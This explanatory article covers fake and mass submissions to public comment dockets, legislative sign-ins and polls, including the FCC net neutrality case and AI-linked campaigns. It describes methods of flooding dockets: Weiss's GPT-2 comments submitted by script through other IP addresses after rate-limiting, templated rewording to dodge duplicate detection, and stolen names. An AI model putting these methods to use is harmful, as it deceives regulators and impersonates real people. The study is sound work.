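# AI agent blocs in voting, polling and public comment processes

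## How institutions count voices, and what a bloc of AI agents is

Legislatures, regulators and websites often learn what people want by counting responses from whoever chooses to take part. A committee lets the public sign in for or against a bill, an agency collects comments on a draft rule, and an online shop averages its star ratings. The people who read these tallies usually assume that each entry stands for roughly one person who cared enough to make it. AI agents make that assumption less reliable, because one operator can run thousands of them. An AI agent is a language model (software that produces text in reply to instructions) connected to tools, so it can carry out a task such as filling in a form without a person doing each step.

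In February 2026, the Finance Committee of Washington state's House of Representatives faced an older version of the problem at a hearing on a bill to tax incomes above $1 million. Anyone could register as "pro" or "con" through an online form without testifying, and shortly before the hearing House Republicans were advertising more than 100,000 "con" entries. The form asked for a name, an address and contact details, but the legislature did not appear to verify any of them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026). If it did not, nobody at the hearing could tell how many people the total represented. State senator Victoria Hunt, a co-sponsor of the bill, found her own name among its opponents, as did a union official, whose entry was timestamped 4:32 a.m. Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the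 tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 impersonations and found over 22,000 duplicates for the House hearing alone. The Senate's Republican leader had said that duplicates at an earlier Senate hearing were few and appeared on both sides. The House committee's chair, April Berg, opened the session by warning members that someone had manipulated the sign-ins, as FOX 13 Seattle reported in *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*.

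Nothing in this reporting points to AI, and a simple script with a list of names would have been enough. But an agent bloc could distort this kind of tally. An agent bloc is a group of AI agents whose submissions, votes or ratings push the same way because they share an operator, instructions or an underlying model. When one party poses as many participants in a system that gives each participant a share of influence, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. Sybil attacks are older than language models, and no system can fully rule them out without an outside authority to vouch for identities. If N people take part honestly and one operator adds k accounts, the operator holds k/(N + k) of the total. For example, if 300 real people have commented, an operator needs 301 fake commenters for a majority.

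### Whose voice goes into the count

How far a bloc can get depends mostly on whom the institution lets into the tally.

Officials in state elections keep a register of eligible people, and each name on it gets one ballot. Running ten thousand agents adds no names to it. To gain a ballot, an operator would have to register a false person or take over a real person's ballot. Either leaves an entry that officials can compare with something outside the computer, such as an address, a signature, or a voter who arrives to find that somebody has already voted in their name. Because each ballot is tied to the register, an agent that is better at filling in forms does not gain much.

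A campaign can still target the voter roll. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand on a government service to AI. A few were organised campaigns, including some in the United States that challenged voter-roll entries in bulk. The operator of such a campaign tries to get officials to strike voters off, without any agent casting a vote, and may swamp the election office even if every challenge fails.

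Petitions combine a register with self-selection, because anyone may sign but only registered voters' signatures count. When opponents of the Washington tax first tried to force a referendum, they needed signatures from 154,455 registered voters. Election officials recommended submitting at least 195,000, about a quarter more, to allow for invalid ones, according to OPB's *Washington Supreme Court bats down referendum attempt targeting income tax* (2026). The referendum attempt failed in court, and the opponents turned to an initiative to repeal the tax. They gathered over 500,000 signatures, which the Secretary of State's office verified, according to Mizes-Tan's *‘Millionaires tax’ repeal effort will hit Washington ballots this fall* (2026).

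In November, the tax went to a vote of all registered voters. Election-night returns in OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026) favoured the tax, and Law360's *Wash. Voters Reject Repeal Of Tax On Millionaires* confirmed the result. In February, opponents had put the share of "con" sign-ins at 90%. The vote does not show that those sign-ins were mostly fake, because people who hate a tax have more reason to fill in a form about it than people who mildly approve, and more than eight months of campaigning separated the two counts. Even without AI agents, a tally of entirely genuine volunteers can differ widely from the views of the electorate.

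Pollsters who use random samples do not accept volunteers. They draw names or addresses by chance and survey only the people drawn, so an operator with a million agents cannot make the pollster pick any of them. The method is still vulnerable if someone in the sample hands the questionnaire to an AI. Many online polls recruit their respondents from volunteers and so lack this protection.

An open count tallies whoever chooses to take part, without the safeguard of a register of eligible people or a random sample. Comment dockets (the public files of comments on proposed rules), legislative sign-ins, web polls and most star ratings are open counts. Nobody knows how many people could have taken part, so officials cannot calculate turnout, and an implausible total does not stand out the way 120% turnout in a village would. The displayed total may not even be a count of people. Until September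 2026, anyone attaching a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, could declare how many people it represented, and the site added that figure to the public total, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) showed in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*.

The remaining method is to count holdings rather than people. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group runs shared funds or software by votes recorded on a blockchain, and a member's voting weight commonly depends on how many tokens they own. Someone with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 votes whether the tokens sit in one account or in a thousand, so the plain Sybil attack gains nothing. However, a single rich holder can outvote everybody else, and the result doesn't show how many people support a proposal.

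### What the number is for

In an election or a token vote, the tally determines the outcome. False entries change that outcome only if they push the tally across the threshold.

Most open counts are not formally binding. Legislators in Washington were free to ignore the sign-ins, and the state Senate passed the tax in spite of them. US federal agencies have similar freedom when they write regulations. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the comment process, does not require an agency to consider how many comments arrive. The substance of the distinct arguments matters instead. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments in federal jobs, suspect that a large total can hide the few comments with information an agency could use.

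People nevertheless treat the number as evidence of opinion. Marcum and Paine accept that it can be a rough measure of support, and the Republican leader in Washington's Senate cited 60,000 sign-ins as proof of "overwhelming opposition". Each extra thousand entries makes the claim a little more persuasive to someone with no other information, and there is no threshold an operator must reach. The claim becomes much less persuasive once that person learns that the entries were easy to fake.

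*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law article, proposes a compromise in which agencies could count form letters to gauge how much the public cares about an issue, without treating each copy as independent technical evidence. Software would group comments by the objection they raise, and the agency would answer each group. This protects the assessment of arguments rather well, because repeating an objection does not make it stronger. The measure of public concern remains vulnerable to manipulation, because it still depends on each letter having a willing sender. The article proposes that agencies flag near-duplicates that a single entity generates with AI, but this requires agencies to be able to identify them.

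Counts also draw attention, so false entries may have an effect even if officials later throw them out. Federal dockets rarely pass 100,000 comments, Marcum and Paine note, and one that does can bring a lot of press coverage to a rule that reporters would otherwise have ignored. A high total can also be used to recruit people. House Republicans in Washington posted on Facebook that more than 70,000 people had signed in against the tax, called it a record, and asked readers to add their voices. Any fake sign-ins in that total would have helped recruit real people.

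### Effort as a filter

Open counts have few safeguards, and institutions relied on them partly because taking part was a nuisance. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes institutions that relied on the difficulty of writing to keep volume down. One example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting stories in 2023 because so many submissions came from AI. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), the British civic-technology organisation mySociety applies the same idea to planning objections, letters to representatives and consultation responses, all of which it regards as limited by the effort involved.

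In the underlying model, people send a message when the benefit they expect outweighs the effort of sending it, so making it easier brings more messages even if nobody's opinions have changed. This can happen without AI. Schmitz and colleagues cite earlier research in Boston, where an app for requesting municipal services led to 33% more reports.

The effort of writing to a legislator kept the number of messages to what staff could read. It also made each message informative, because a person who gave up an evening to write probably cared about the subject. More staff, or AI tools for sorting messages, can help offices handle a larger volume, but they cannot restore this evidence of how much senders care. mySociety warns against systems that treat volume as a proxy for strength of feeling, since AI use will keep making it less reliable.

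The broadest collection of evidence is *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, in which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made nearly effortless, including letters to elected officials, public comments, petitions and product reviews. The best measurement in it comes from Cui, Dias and Ye of Yale, who studied 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. AI use raised an applicant's callback rate by 51%, while the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 51%. Employers had used tailoring to judge who was serious, and once anyone could produce it without effort, they turned to applicants' work histories instead. A legislator's office has no equivalent record for the strangers who write to it.

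In another of Narayanan's examples, from a trade article about a single Californian firm, AI cut the time to draft a personalised sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. At that rate, drafting 10,000 messages takes 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's full-time work, instead of 2,500 hours, or more than a year. An agent that also finds the right page, fills in the form and submits it removes most of the remaining human work.

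Public bodies have noticed that AI makes text easy to produce. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from the UK's information regulator (the ICO), suggests that AI may explain why many authorities received more information requests in 2025, and reports practitioners' complaints that such requests can be very long and repetitive. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) describes the same change in letters to British MPs, which used to take time and some knowledge of how government works.

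There is much less evidence of automated form-filling. In 87% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues gathered, AI supplied cheap, legally sophisticated text, and a person almost always did the rest by hand. They found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites alone, although their definition of an agent is broad enough to include ordinary chatbots. One explanation is that text generation matured first. Another is that officials notice strange prose, whereas an agent's entry in a short structured form may look exactly like a person's. Web polls, star ratings and sign-ins with a name and a "con" button contain no prose, so the lack of documented cases is weak reassurance about the open counts that are easiest to automate. It is also impossible to tell from the 84 cases how much AI contributed to any surge, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

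Some people have reason to welcome the loss of this filter, because it screened out those who lacked free time, schooling or money as well as those who lacked conviction. Schneier argues that everyone should have the writing help that the rich have always been able to hire.

### One operator, or one model

Schneier worries about lobbyists who use AI to write many letters and pass them off as the views of separate people. This is an operator's bloc, in which one operator controls many accounts. When bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million comments from fake constituents in its 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, regulators found out only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so alike, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. A language model can avoid that similarity by wording every comment differently.

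A bloc can form without a lobbyist planning it. mySociety points out that chatbots now prompt people to take part, with offers such as "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?" Suppose ten thousand people ask the same chatbot about a late bus and accept that offer. The transport authority receives ten thousand complaints, perhaps with much the same reasoning and the same proposed remedy. Every sender is a real person who agreed to complain and did so once. The headcount is correct and there is no Sybil attack, but the complaints may contain fewer than ten thousand independent judgements, because one model helped to form them all. Most of the cases in the collection by Schmitz and colleagues involve ordinary users acting in good faith, and blocs of this sort could form from such use.

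The two kinds call for different remedies. A reliable identity check would remove an operator's extra accounts but would not affect ten thousand real people using one chatbot. A ban on machine-written text would restrict the honest ones among those people, but an operator who already lies about names would readily lie about authorship too.

Some arrangements fit neither description neatly. An advocacy group could give each of its members an agent that writes and files a comment on request. The members are real people and each has consented, but a single organisation wrote the agents' instructions. Every member would pass an identity check, yet the number of comments would still depend heavily on how many people the group could reach.

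## Astroturfing, mass campaigns and comments in stolen names

Advocacy groups gave their members ready-made letters long before AI agents existed, and most people regard that as ordinary politics. Astroturfing, by contrast, is an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous public opinion. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign imitates a grassroots one. New York's attorney general, quoted in SecureWorld (2021), defines it slightly more narrowly, as paid campaigns that pass for genuine, unpaid support. The sociologist Edward Walker (2021), in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, describes an industry of firms that run these campaigns. Their techniques include fraud, recruiting people to pose as unprompted supporters, and paying activists.

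An honest organiser may produce as many letters as a dishonest one, but is open about organising them. If a birdwatching society emails its members and 40,000 of them send the society's letter to an agency, the total depends on the size of the mailing list as well as on how members feel. Officials can allow for this because they can see that the society organised the letters.

### Three overlapping categories

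In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguished three kinds of comment that were troubling agencies. Mass comments come in large volumes from members of the public, often as identical letters in an organised campaign. Computer-generated comments have content produced by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them.

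A comment can belong to more than one of these categories, because they concern different things: the number of comments, the origin of the text and whether the signature is genuine. A form letter that thousands of people willingly sign is only a mass comment. The most common text in the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality was probably largely of this kind. The Pew Research Center study *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) counted 2.8 million copies of that text and traced the wording to a campaign website.

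Someone who asks a chatbot for a comment, agrees with the result and sends it under their own name has submitted a computer-generated comment, but not a mass comment or one in a false name. If ten thousand people do the same, their comments are both mass and computer-generated, but each is still signed by a real person who agrees with it.

A comment can be falsely attributed without being part of a mass campaign or generated by a computer. Walker recounts that in 2009 a public affairs firm working for a pro-coal group forged letters against climate legislation in the names of local civil rights leaders, women's groups and veterans. A forger can also attach one human-written text to thousands of stolen names, as several contractors did in the net neutrality proceeding. Another contractor's comments in that proceeding fell into all three categories, because software had varied the text more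 than a million times and the names belonged to people who had never agreed to comment.

Two common practices fit the scheme poorly. The first is commenting under an invented name, which makes the comment fake but doesn't attribute it to a real person who might discover it and complain. The second is having an AI agent file a letter that its users wrote themselves. The submission is automated, but the comment doesn't count as computer-generated because the scheme classifies text by who or what wrote it, regardless of how it reached the agency.

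The Conference wanted agencies to treat the three kinds differently. For mass comments, it suggested software that groups duplicates and encouraged organisers to send one letter with many signatures. It advised agencies to flag computer-generated comments where they could, and to let people have comments in their name removed or anonymised. It said that mass participation was not a problem in itself. Some campaigners had been uneasy about an earlier draft, and Free Press published a statement in 2021 insisting that agencies must not treat comments from the general public like fraudulent ones.

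### The net neutrality docket

In 2017, the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. Hitlin and colleagues downloaded the 21.7 million comments submitted online between April and August, up from nearly four million in the previous net neutrality proceeding in 2014. After grouping near-identical texts, they found that only 6% of the comments were unique. Seven texts made up 38% of all comments, and six of the seven opposed net neutrality. The contact details were often useless. Nearly 17,000 comments gave the author's name as "Net Neutrality", and only 3% of all comments had definitely passed the FCC's check that an email address was real.

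These figures measure how repetitive the docket was, not how much of it was fake. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017), a statement from a group that wanted to keep the rules, complained that the Pew study had conflated legitimate campaigning with fraud. The complaint has some merit. Hitlin and colleagues treated simultaneous arrivals as a likely sign of automation, but a campaign could collect signatures for weeks and deliver them all at once. The FCC let organisers upload comments in bulk, according to BuzzFeed News' 2019 investigation *The New Way To Hack Democracy*. The largest batch, 475,482 comments in one second on July 19, consisted almost entirely of variations on a pro-neutrality campaign's letter. Hitlin and colleagues also pointed out that 286 copies bore the name "Andrew", which is not strange among nearly half a million comments.

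Unlike outside researchers, New York's attorney general could issue subpoenas, and sent them to more than a dozen organisations. The office published its findings in May 2021. According to Arbel's Associated Press report, *New York Attorney General* (2021), nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry had paid for more than 8.5 million of them, all supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million supporting the rules, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the United States.

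By these figures, slightly more fake comments supported net neutrality (9.3 million) than opposed it (8.5 million), so they roughly cancelled each other out. An official who wanted to know what the remaining four million or so commenters thought would still have had to find their comments first. The data scientist Jeff Kao tried this in 2017 by setting aside duplicates and prewritten letters. He estimated that 99.7% of the remaining comments favoured keeping the rules, BuzzFeed News reported. His method also discarded every real person who had signed a form letter, so the figure describes people who wrote their own comments, not the public as a whole.

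### Buying names, and inventing them

The industry's campaign began with a document that circulated among senior broadband executives in January 2017, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. It suggested paying for comments that would help the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, justify repeal. Arbel quotes internal papers describing this as "volume and intellectual cover". The executives worked through a nonprofit called Broadband for America, which spent $4.2 million generating the comments, or roughly 50 cents per fake comment. Other nonprofits fronted the campaign and ran their own comment pages, but few people used those pages.

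To get enough comments, the campaign used lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. A typical lead generator's site offers a gift card or entry in a prize draw to anyone who registers a name and address. The plan was to show visitors an appeal about net neutrality as well and ask if they would agree to have a comment sent in their name. The campaign used six lead generators, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The firms copied the details of people who had registered for earlier offers and, without asking them, recorded them as having consented. When people complained, Fluent, the largest supplier, allegedly fabricated web pages to show where they had supposedly agreed. Some firms passed the work on to subcontractors, one of which ran no registration sites.

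In one chain of contracts, Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired Media Bridge, which hired LCX Digital, a small Californian advertising firm. LCX claimed that its online advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. New York's investigators found that none of these people had agreed to comment, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. LCX had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen by a hacker, which had been free to download since 2016. It had reused most of the rest from a campaign a year earlier in a different FCC proceeding.

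With so many contractors involved, each company could cite assurances from the next. The consultancy's lawyer said its vendors had promised to validate the data, and Media Bridge denied any fraud. New York did not accuse the broadband companies of breaking the law because it found no evidence that they knew directly what the lead generators were doing. But it criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs, including complaints from people who had found their own names in the docket.

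The student did not use contractors. According to TidBITS (2021), the student took identities from a website that generates fake names and a disposable email service, and submitted the comments with automated software. In 2019, BuzzFeed News described nearly eight million identical one-sentence comments with disposable email addresses, many of them listing streets that did not exist in the cities named. These comments match the student's in number and method. Neither side needed a language model, and the student did not need much money.

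### How the fakes came to light

Most of the fakes were easy to recognise as copies, but one group used varied wording to make each comment look different. Fortune (2017) described how its text swapped "individual citizens" for "people like me", or "services" for "products". A template can produce many versions because the options for each blank multiply. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020), from the Technology Policy Institute, describes a template whose six blanks, with 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 options, yield 1,440 different letters, and another that yields 419,904. Letters from the same template still share a structure, and Kao found 1.3 million such comments by clustering similar texts with software.

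The repetition that the Brennan Center credits with exposing the scheme certainly led reporters to these comments, but much of the proof came from the names. BuzzFeed News checked the email addresses in Media Bridge's uploads against known data breaches and found 94% of them in a single breach. No other large uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. Media Bridge replied that most Americans appear in breached databases, so a high match rate was a sign of real people. That might explain a high match rate with breaches in general, but not with one particular breach, or why a street address in the comments had underscores instead of spaces, exactly as in the stolen file. The uploads also included a Luke Skywalker of Marietta, Georgia, whose details came from the same file.

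More recent campaigns have used commercial AI platforms, but varying the wording of comments does not hide that the names came from a stolen mailing list. An operator would also need names that investigators cannot trace to one source, and would have to hope that few of the people named search the docket.

### What the fraud cost

New York settled with three lead generators in 2021 and with three more in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reported penalties of $615,000 for the 2023 settlements. The table takes its penalties from MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality* and a Good Jobs First database, and its comment volumes from SecureWorld and The Independent.

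| Firm | Fake comments or responses supplied | Penalty | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 2021 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $550,000 | 2021 |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $150,000 | 2021 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $400,000 | 2023 |
| Lead ID and Ifficient | 1.5 million and more than 840,000 | $215,000 together | 2023 |

Fluent's penalty was about 77 cents per fake comment, and LCX's was about 27 cents. The 2021 settlements also required the firms to change how they run advocacy campaigns, but Fluent told its investors that it had already made most of the changes. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* (2023) criticized the second announcement for not naming any broadband companies. The lead generators paid all of the penalties, which totaled about $5 million, not much more than the broadband industry had spent on the comments.

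SecureWorld reported that three of the lead generators in the industry's net neutrality campaign had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns and had engaged in fraud in nearly all of them. They had produced over a million fake comments for other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

The extent of the harm is disputed. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article that grew out of research for the Administrative Conference, concludes that such comments were not a crisis for federal regulation. Its research team, which interviewed agency staff in 2020, knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm to rulemaking. That was a reasonable judgement about the content of regulations at a time when few people could easily generate convincing text, but it leaves out other harms. For example, an Oregon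 woman found a comment in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before its date, and the FCC offered no way to remove it.

In 2018, the majority leader of the South Carolina House received a form letter in a good friend's name about the sale of an energy company. He called the friend, who had not sent it. An industry group had solicited the letters, and LCX had reportedly worked on the campaign. "It poisoned the well," he told BuzzFeed News, because he now wondered whether each new email was fake.

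### Hard cases

If the lead generators had done what they promised, their campaign would have been harder to classify. Suppose a visitor who sincerely opposes net neutrality agrees to submit a comment under their own name in return for a gift card. If the organiser tells the FCC about the gift cards, the campaign is not astroturfing because nothing is disguised, although officials should expect the reward to have drawn in people who would not otherwise have commented. If the organiser does not disclose them, it is astroturfing even though the commenter is sincere, because the FCC will mistake paid participation for unprompted participation. An organiser would also struggle to show that everyone who clicked for a gift card held the opinion they signed.

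A union that asks its members to send a form letter is a simpler case, at least while the letters are identical. The Brennan Center describes astroturfing as recruiting people to send letters, often prewritten, that give a false appearance of grassroots sentiment. Members who send a letter because they agree with it are expressing real grassroots sentiment, even if a hostile reader could apply that description to almost any union. The shared wording also makes the union's role obvious.

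Suppose instead that the union uses software to reword every letter so that officials will think members wrote them independently. The Technology Policy Institute paper argues that template comments are not necessarily fraudulent if real people chose the words and signed their true names. That seems right, but a campaign can avoid fraud and still be astroturfing, and here the union is rewording the letters to hide its role as organiser. A member who asks a chatbot to make the union's letter more personal might produce much the same text without meaning to hide anything. An agency could not tell the two apart by reading them. An honest union could avoid suspicion by submitting a single letter with many signatures, as the Administrative Conference suggested.

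The definition of astroturfing is hardest to apply when the funder is hidden but the signatories are all real, willing and unpaid. The nonprofits that fronted for Broadband for America might have been an example if more people had used their comment pages. Each comment in such a campaign expresses the signatory's own opinion, whoever paid for the web page. But the total number of comments depends on how much advertising the funder bought, and officials who don't know about the funder can't allow for that. On this view the campaign is astroturfing, though it is a much smaller wrong than impersonation.

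Applied strictly, the same reasoning would condemn many charities that do not name all their donors. A better test may be whether the funder controls the campaign, as New York found that Broadband for America did, or merely supports a group that would have run it anyway. Answering that requires financial records, because the comments cannot show it even if every name is checked. This is one reason for a proposal, which Walker mentions, to make companies and interest groups disclose what they spend on grassroots lobbying.

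## Comment campaigns run with AI tools

Investigators recognised most of the fake net neutrality comments by their repeated wording. Two years later, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss tested whether a language model could fill a docket with comments that lacked this repetition. He ran the test on Medicaid.gov, where the federal government was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

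Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states, with Idaho's place names swapped in. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A short script then opened the comment page, pasted in one comment, clicked "Finish" and waited a random time before the next. After 897 comments the site began refusing connections from Weiss's laptop, so the script sent the other 104 through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

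The site accepted all 1,001 comments, which made up 55.3% of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss then asked paid online workers to sort a sample of comments into human-written and machine-written. The 108 workers who had first passed a test on more obvious examples were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. When the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency which comments to discard.

Weiss had discarded about half of the generated comments he read, so the workers were judging output that a person had already filtered. A current model would not need this filtering. The workers also saw only comments under 500 characters, which give a model little room for mistakes. A script, not the language model, submitted the comments, and it entered no names. Weiss showed that machine-written text could pass without impersonation or an AI agent.

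### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted on two rules meant to move homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric models, rising to 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Its agenda items usually draw fewer than ten comments, but these drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, and the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

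GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times story, traced the emails to CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and took credit for the campaign in a sponsored trade article. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the local gas utility's parent company, but he did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If so, about one in 25 of them sent a message, and this was a conventional mass comment campaign.

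District staff were suspicious of the comments. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own agency had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weak evidence that the messages were fake, because a platform that sends letters for willing supporters might also use a single address. Staff therefore contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

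Three out of five is 60%, but five replies are too few to give a precise estimate for 20,000 emails. If the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 unauthorised emails. The interval ends there because three or more of the five would be unaware of their emails about 2.5% of the time if 15% of all named senders were unaware, and three or fewer would be unaware about 2.5% of the time if 95% were.

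The five people who replied were not a random sample, because the other 167 never answered. If all 167 had sent the emails themselves, people unaware of the emails would make up less than 2% of the 172, and if none had, nearly 99%. The replies could overstate the true share, because people who discover an email they never wrote have a good reason to respond, and some who clicked a button months earlier may have forgotten. They could also understate it, because an invented person cannot reply. If staff picked the 172 at random, answers from all of them would have had a margin of error under 8 percentage points, so the district might have learned far more from a few days of telephoning.

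The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker still. Clevinger later denied using AI tools in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers them for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata and did not conclude that AI had generated the comments. The magazine's introduction nevertheless blames "AI agents", and Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments". Neither offers evidence that would settle whether AI wrote them. The case also prompted a Californian bill, SB 1159, on whether AI systems count as members of the public.

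Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Weeks before the vote, federal prosecutor Bill Essayli warned the board that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. The gas utility and its allies urged mayors to oppose the rules, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents.

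In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the Bay Area. Takemura reported in mid-March that nobody had opened a formal investigation. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no findings from any of the five offices.

### Other campaigns on energy and housing

The Bay Area emails concerned a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. They were sent through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Takemura, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, notes that ten people named as senders said they had sent nothing. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, later reported that a software company had sent at least 85 letters for the Bay Area Council, a business group. That number is evidence of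 an organised campaign, but not of false names. A Sierra Club organiser, quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), warned of "countless messages" in the names of people who had not agreed to them, but the only confirmed cases are the ten people who denied sending emails.

Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded those emails, because it came after the Chronicle had reported the denials and the Council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for. The district's staff did recommend delaying the rule by a year.

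CiviClick also sent emails in favour of a gas pipeline in North Carolina. Two county commissioners there replied to what they thought were constituents' letters, and learned that the constituents had not written them and did not know what the replies were about. Writing back takes little effort, and it worked as a check here because the messages carried real people's contact details. But two such replies are not enough to show how many of the other senders were genuine.

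In Ohio, energy regulators have received comments against renewable energy under the names of people who never authorised them or do not appear to exist. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), from an association of environmental journalists, reports that regulators have done little about them. These reports concern the names on the comments, and a person with a list of names could have written every comment without AI.

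Planning Magazine also describes a British service, apparently Objector, that uses AI to register a citizen's objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. This isn't impersonation, because the customer is a real person who wants to object. Yet a council would receive an objection to a particular development from someone who may never have looked at the plans. Each project's count would correctly include one objection per person, but the council could no longer infer that the person cared about that project. If the description is right, this service is also closer to an AI agent than any of the other cases, because it files objections without waiting for its user to choose them.

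### What New Mexico's attorney general found

The most detailed official findings of 2026 come from New Mexico, where developers need an air quality permit to power Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Residents said canvassers had approached them and their names later appeared on supportive comments without their permission. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments and published interim findings in October (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise*).

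Between 10,000 and 10,600 of the comments were copies of one letter supporting the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent a single comment. Thousands of people sending a web form letter from their own devices would produce that pattern, but that would not easily explain why most of the copies listed out-of-state phone numbers. Another 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from 17 addresses, an average of 276 each. Either a campaign group forwarding its members' letters from an office or someone inventing the comments could have produced those.

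The clearest evidence of impersonation involves only 22 comments, which one computer sent in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials told Torrez they had not written or authorised them. Torrez concluded that a "substantial share" of the comments overall did not come from members of the public acting on their own. That description covers organised form letters as well as forged comments. Torrez also said the findings did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what they intended.

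Bowling reports no finding about AI. Torrez got further than outside researchers usually can because the state had recorded internet addresses. He asked the environment department to preserve those records and mark the suspect comments as unverified. The department had already changed its comment portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). The attorney general's review was still under way in October.

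### The disputed sign-ins in Washington state

The February sign-ins against Washington's income tax are harder to judge, although anyone could download the list. Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names* counted 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing as well as the 22,251 for the House. The group conceded that some people share a name, but said that certain names appeared 50 or even 100 times. In Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*, the chair of the House committee spoke of "potentially tens of thousands" of fraudulent or duplicate entries. That estimate combines fraud, which is a crime, with duplication, which can be accidental.

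Republicans replied that the opposition was real. Representative Ed Orcutt told FOX 13 Seattle that 100,000 unique individuals had signed in with concerns. According to Citizen Portal's *GOP leaders decry proposed income tax* (2026), an AI-written summary of a briefing, Republican senators said there that they had checked just over 5,000 names and found about 450 duplicates. They attributed the duplicates to people who resubmitted because they thought their first attempt had failed.

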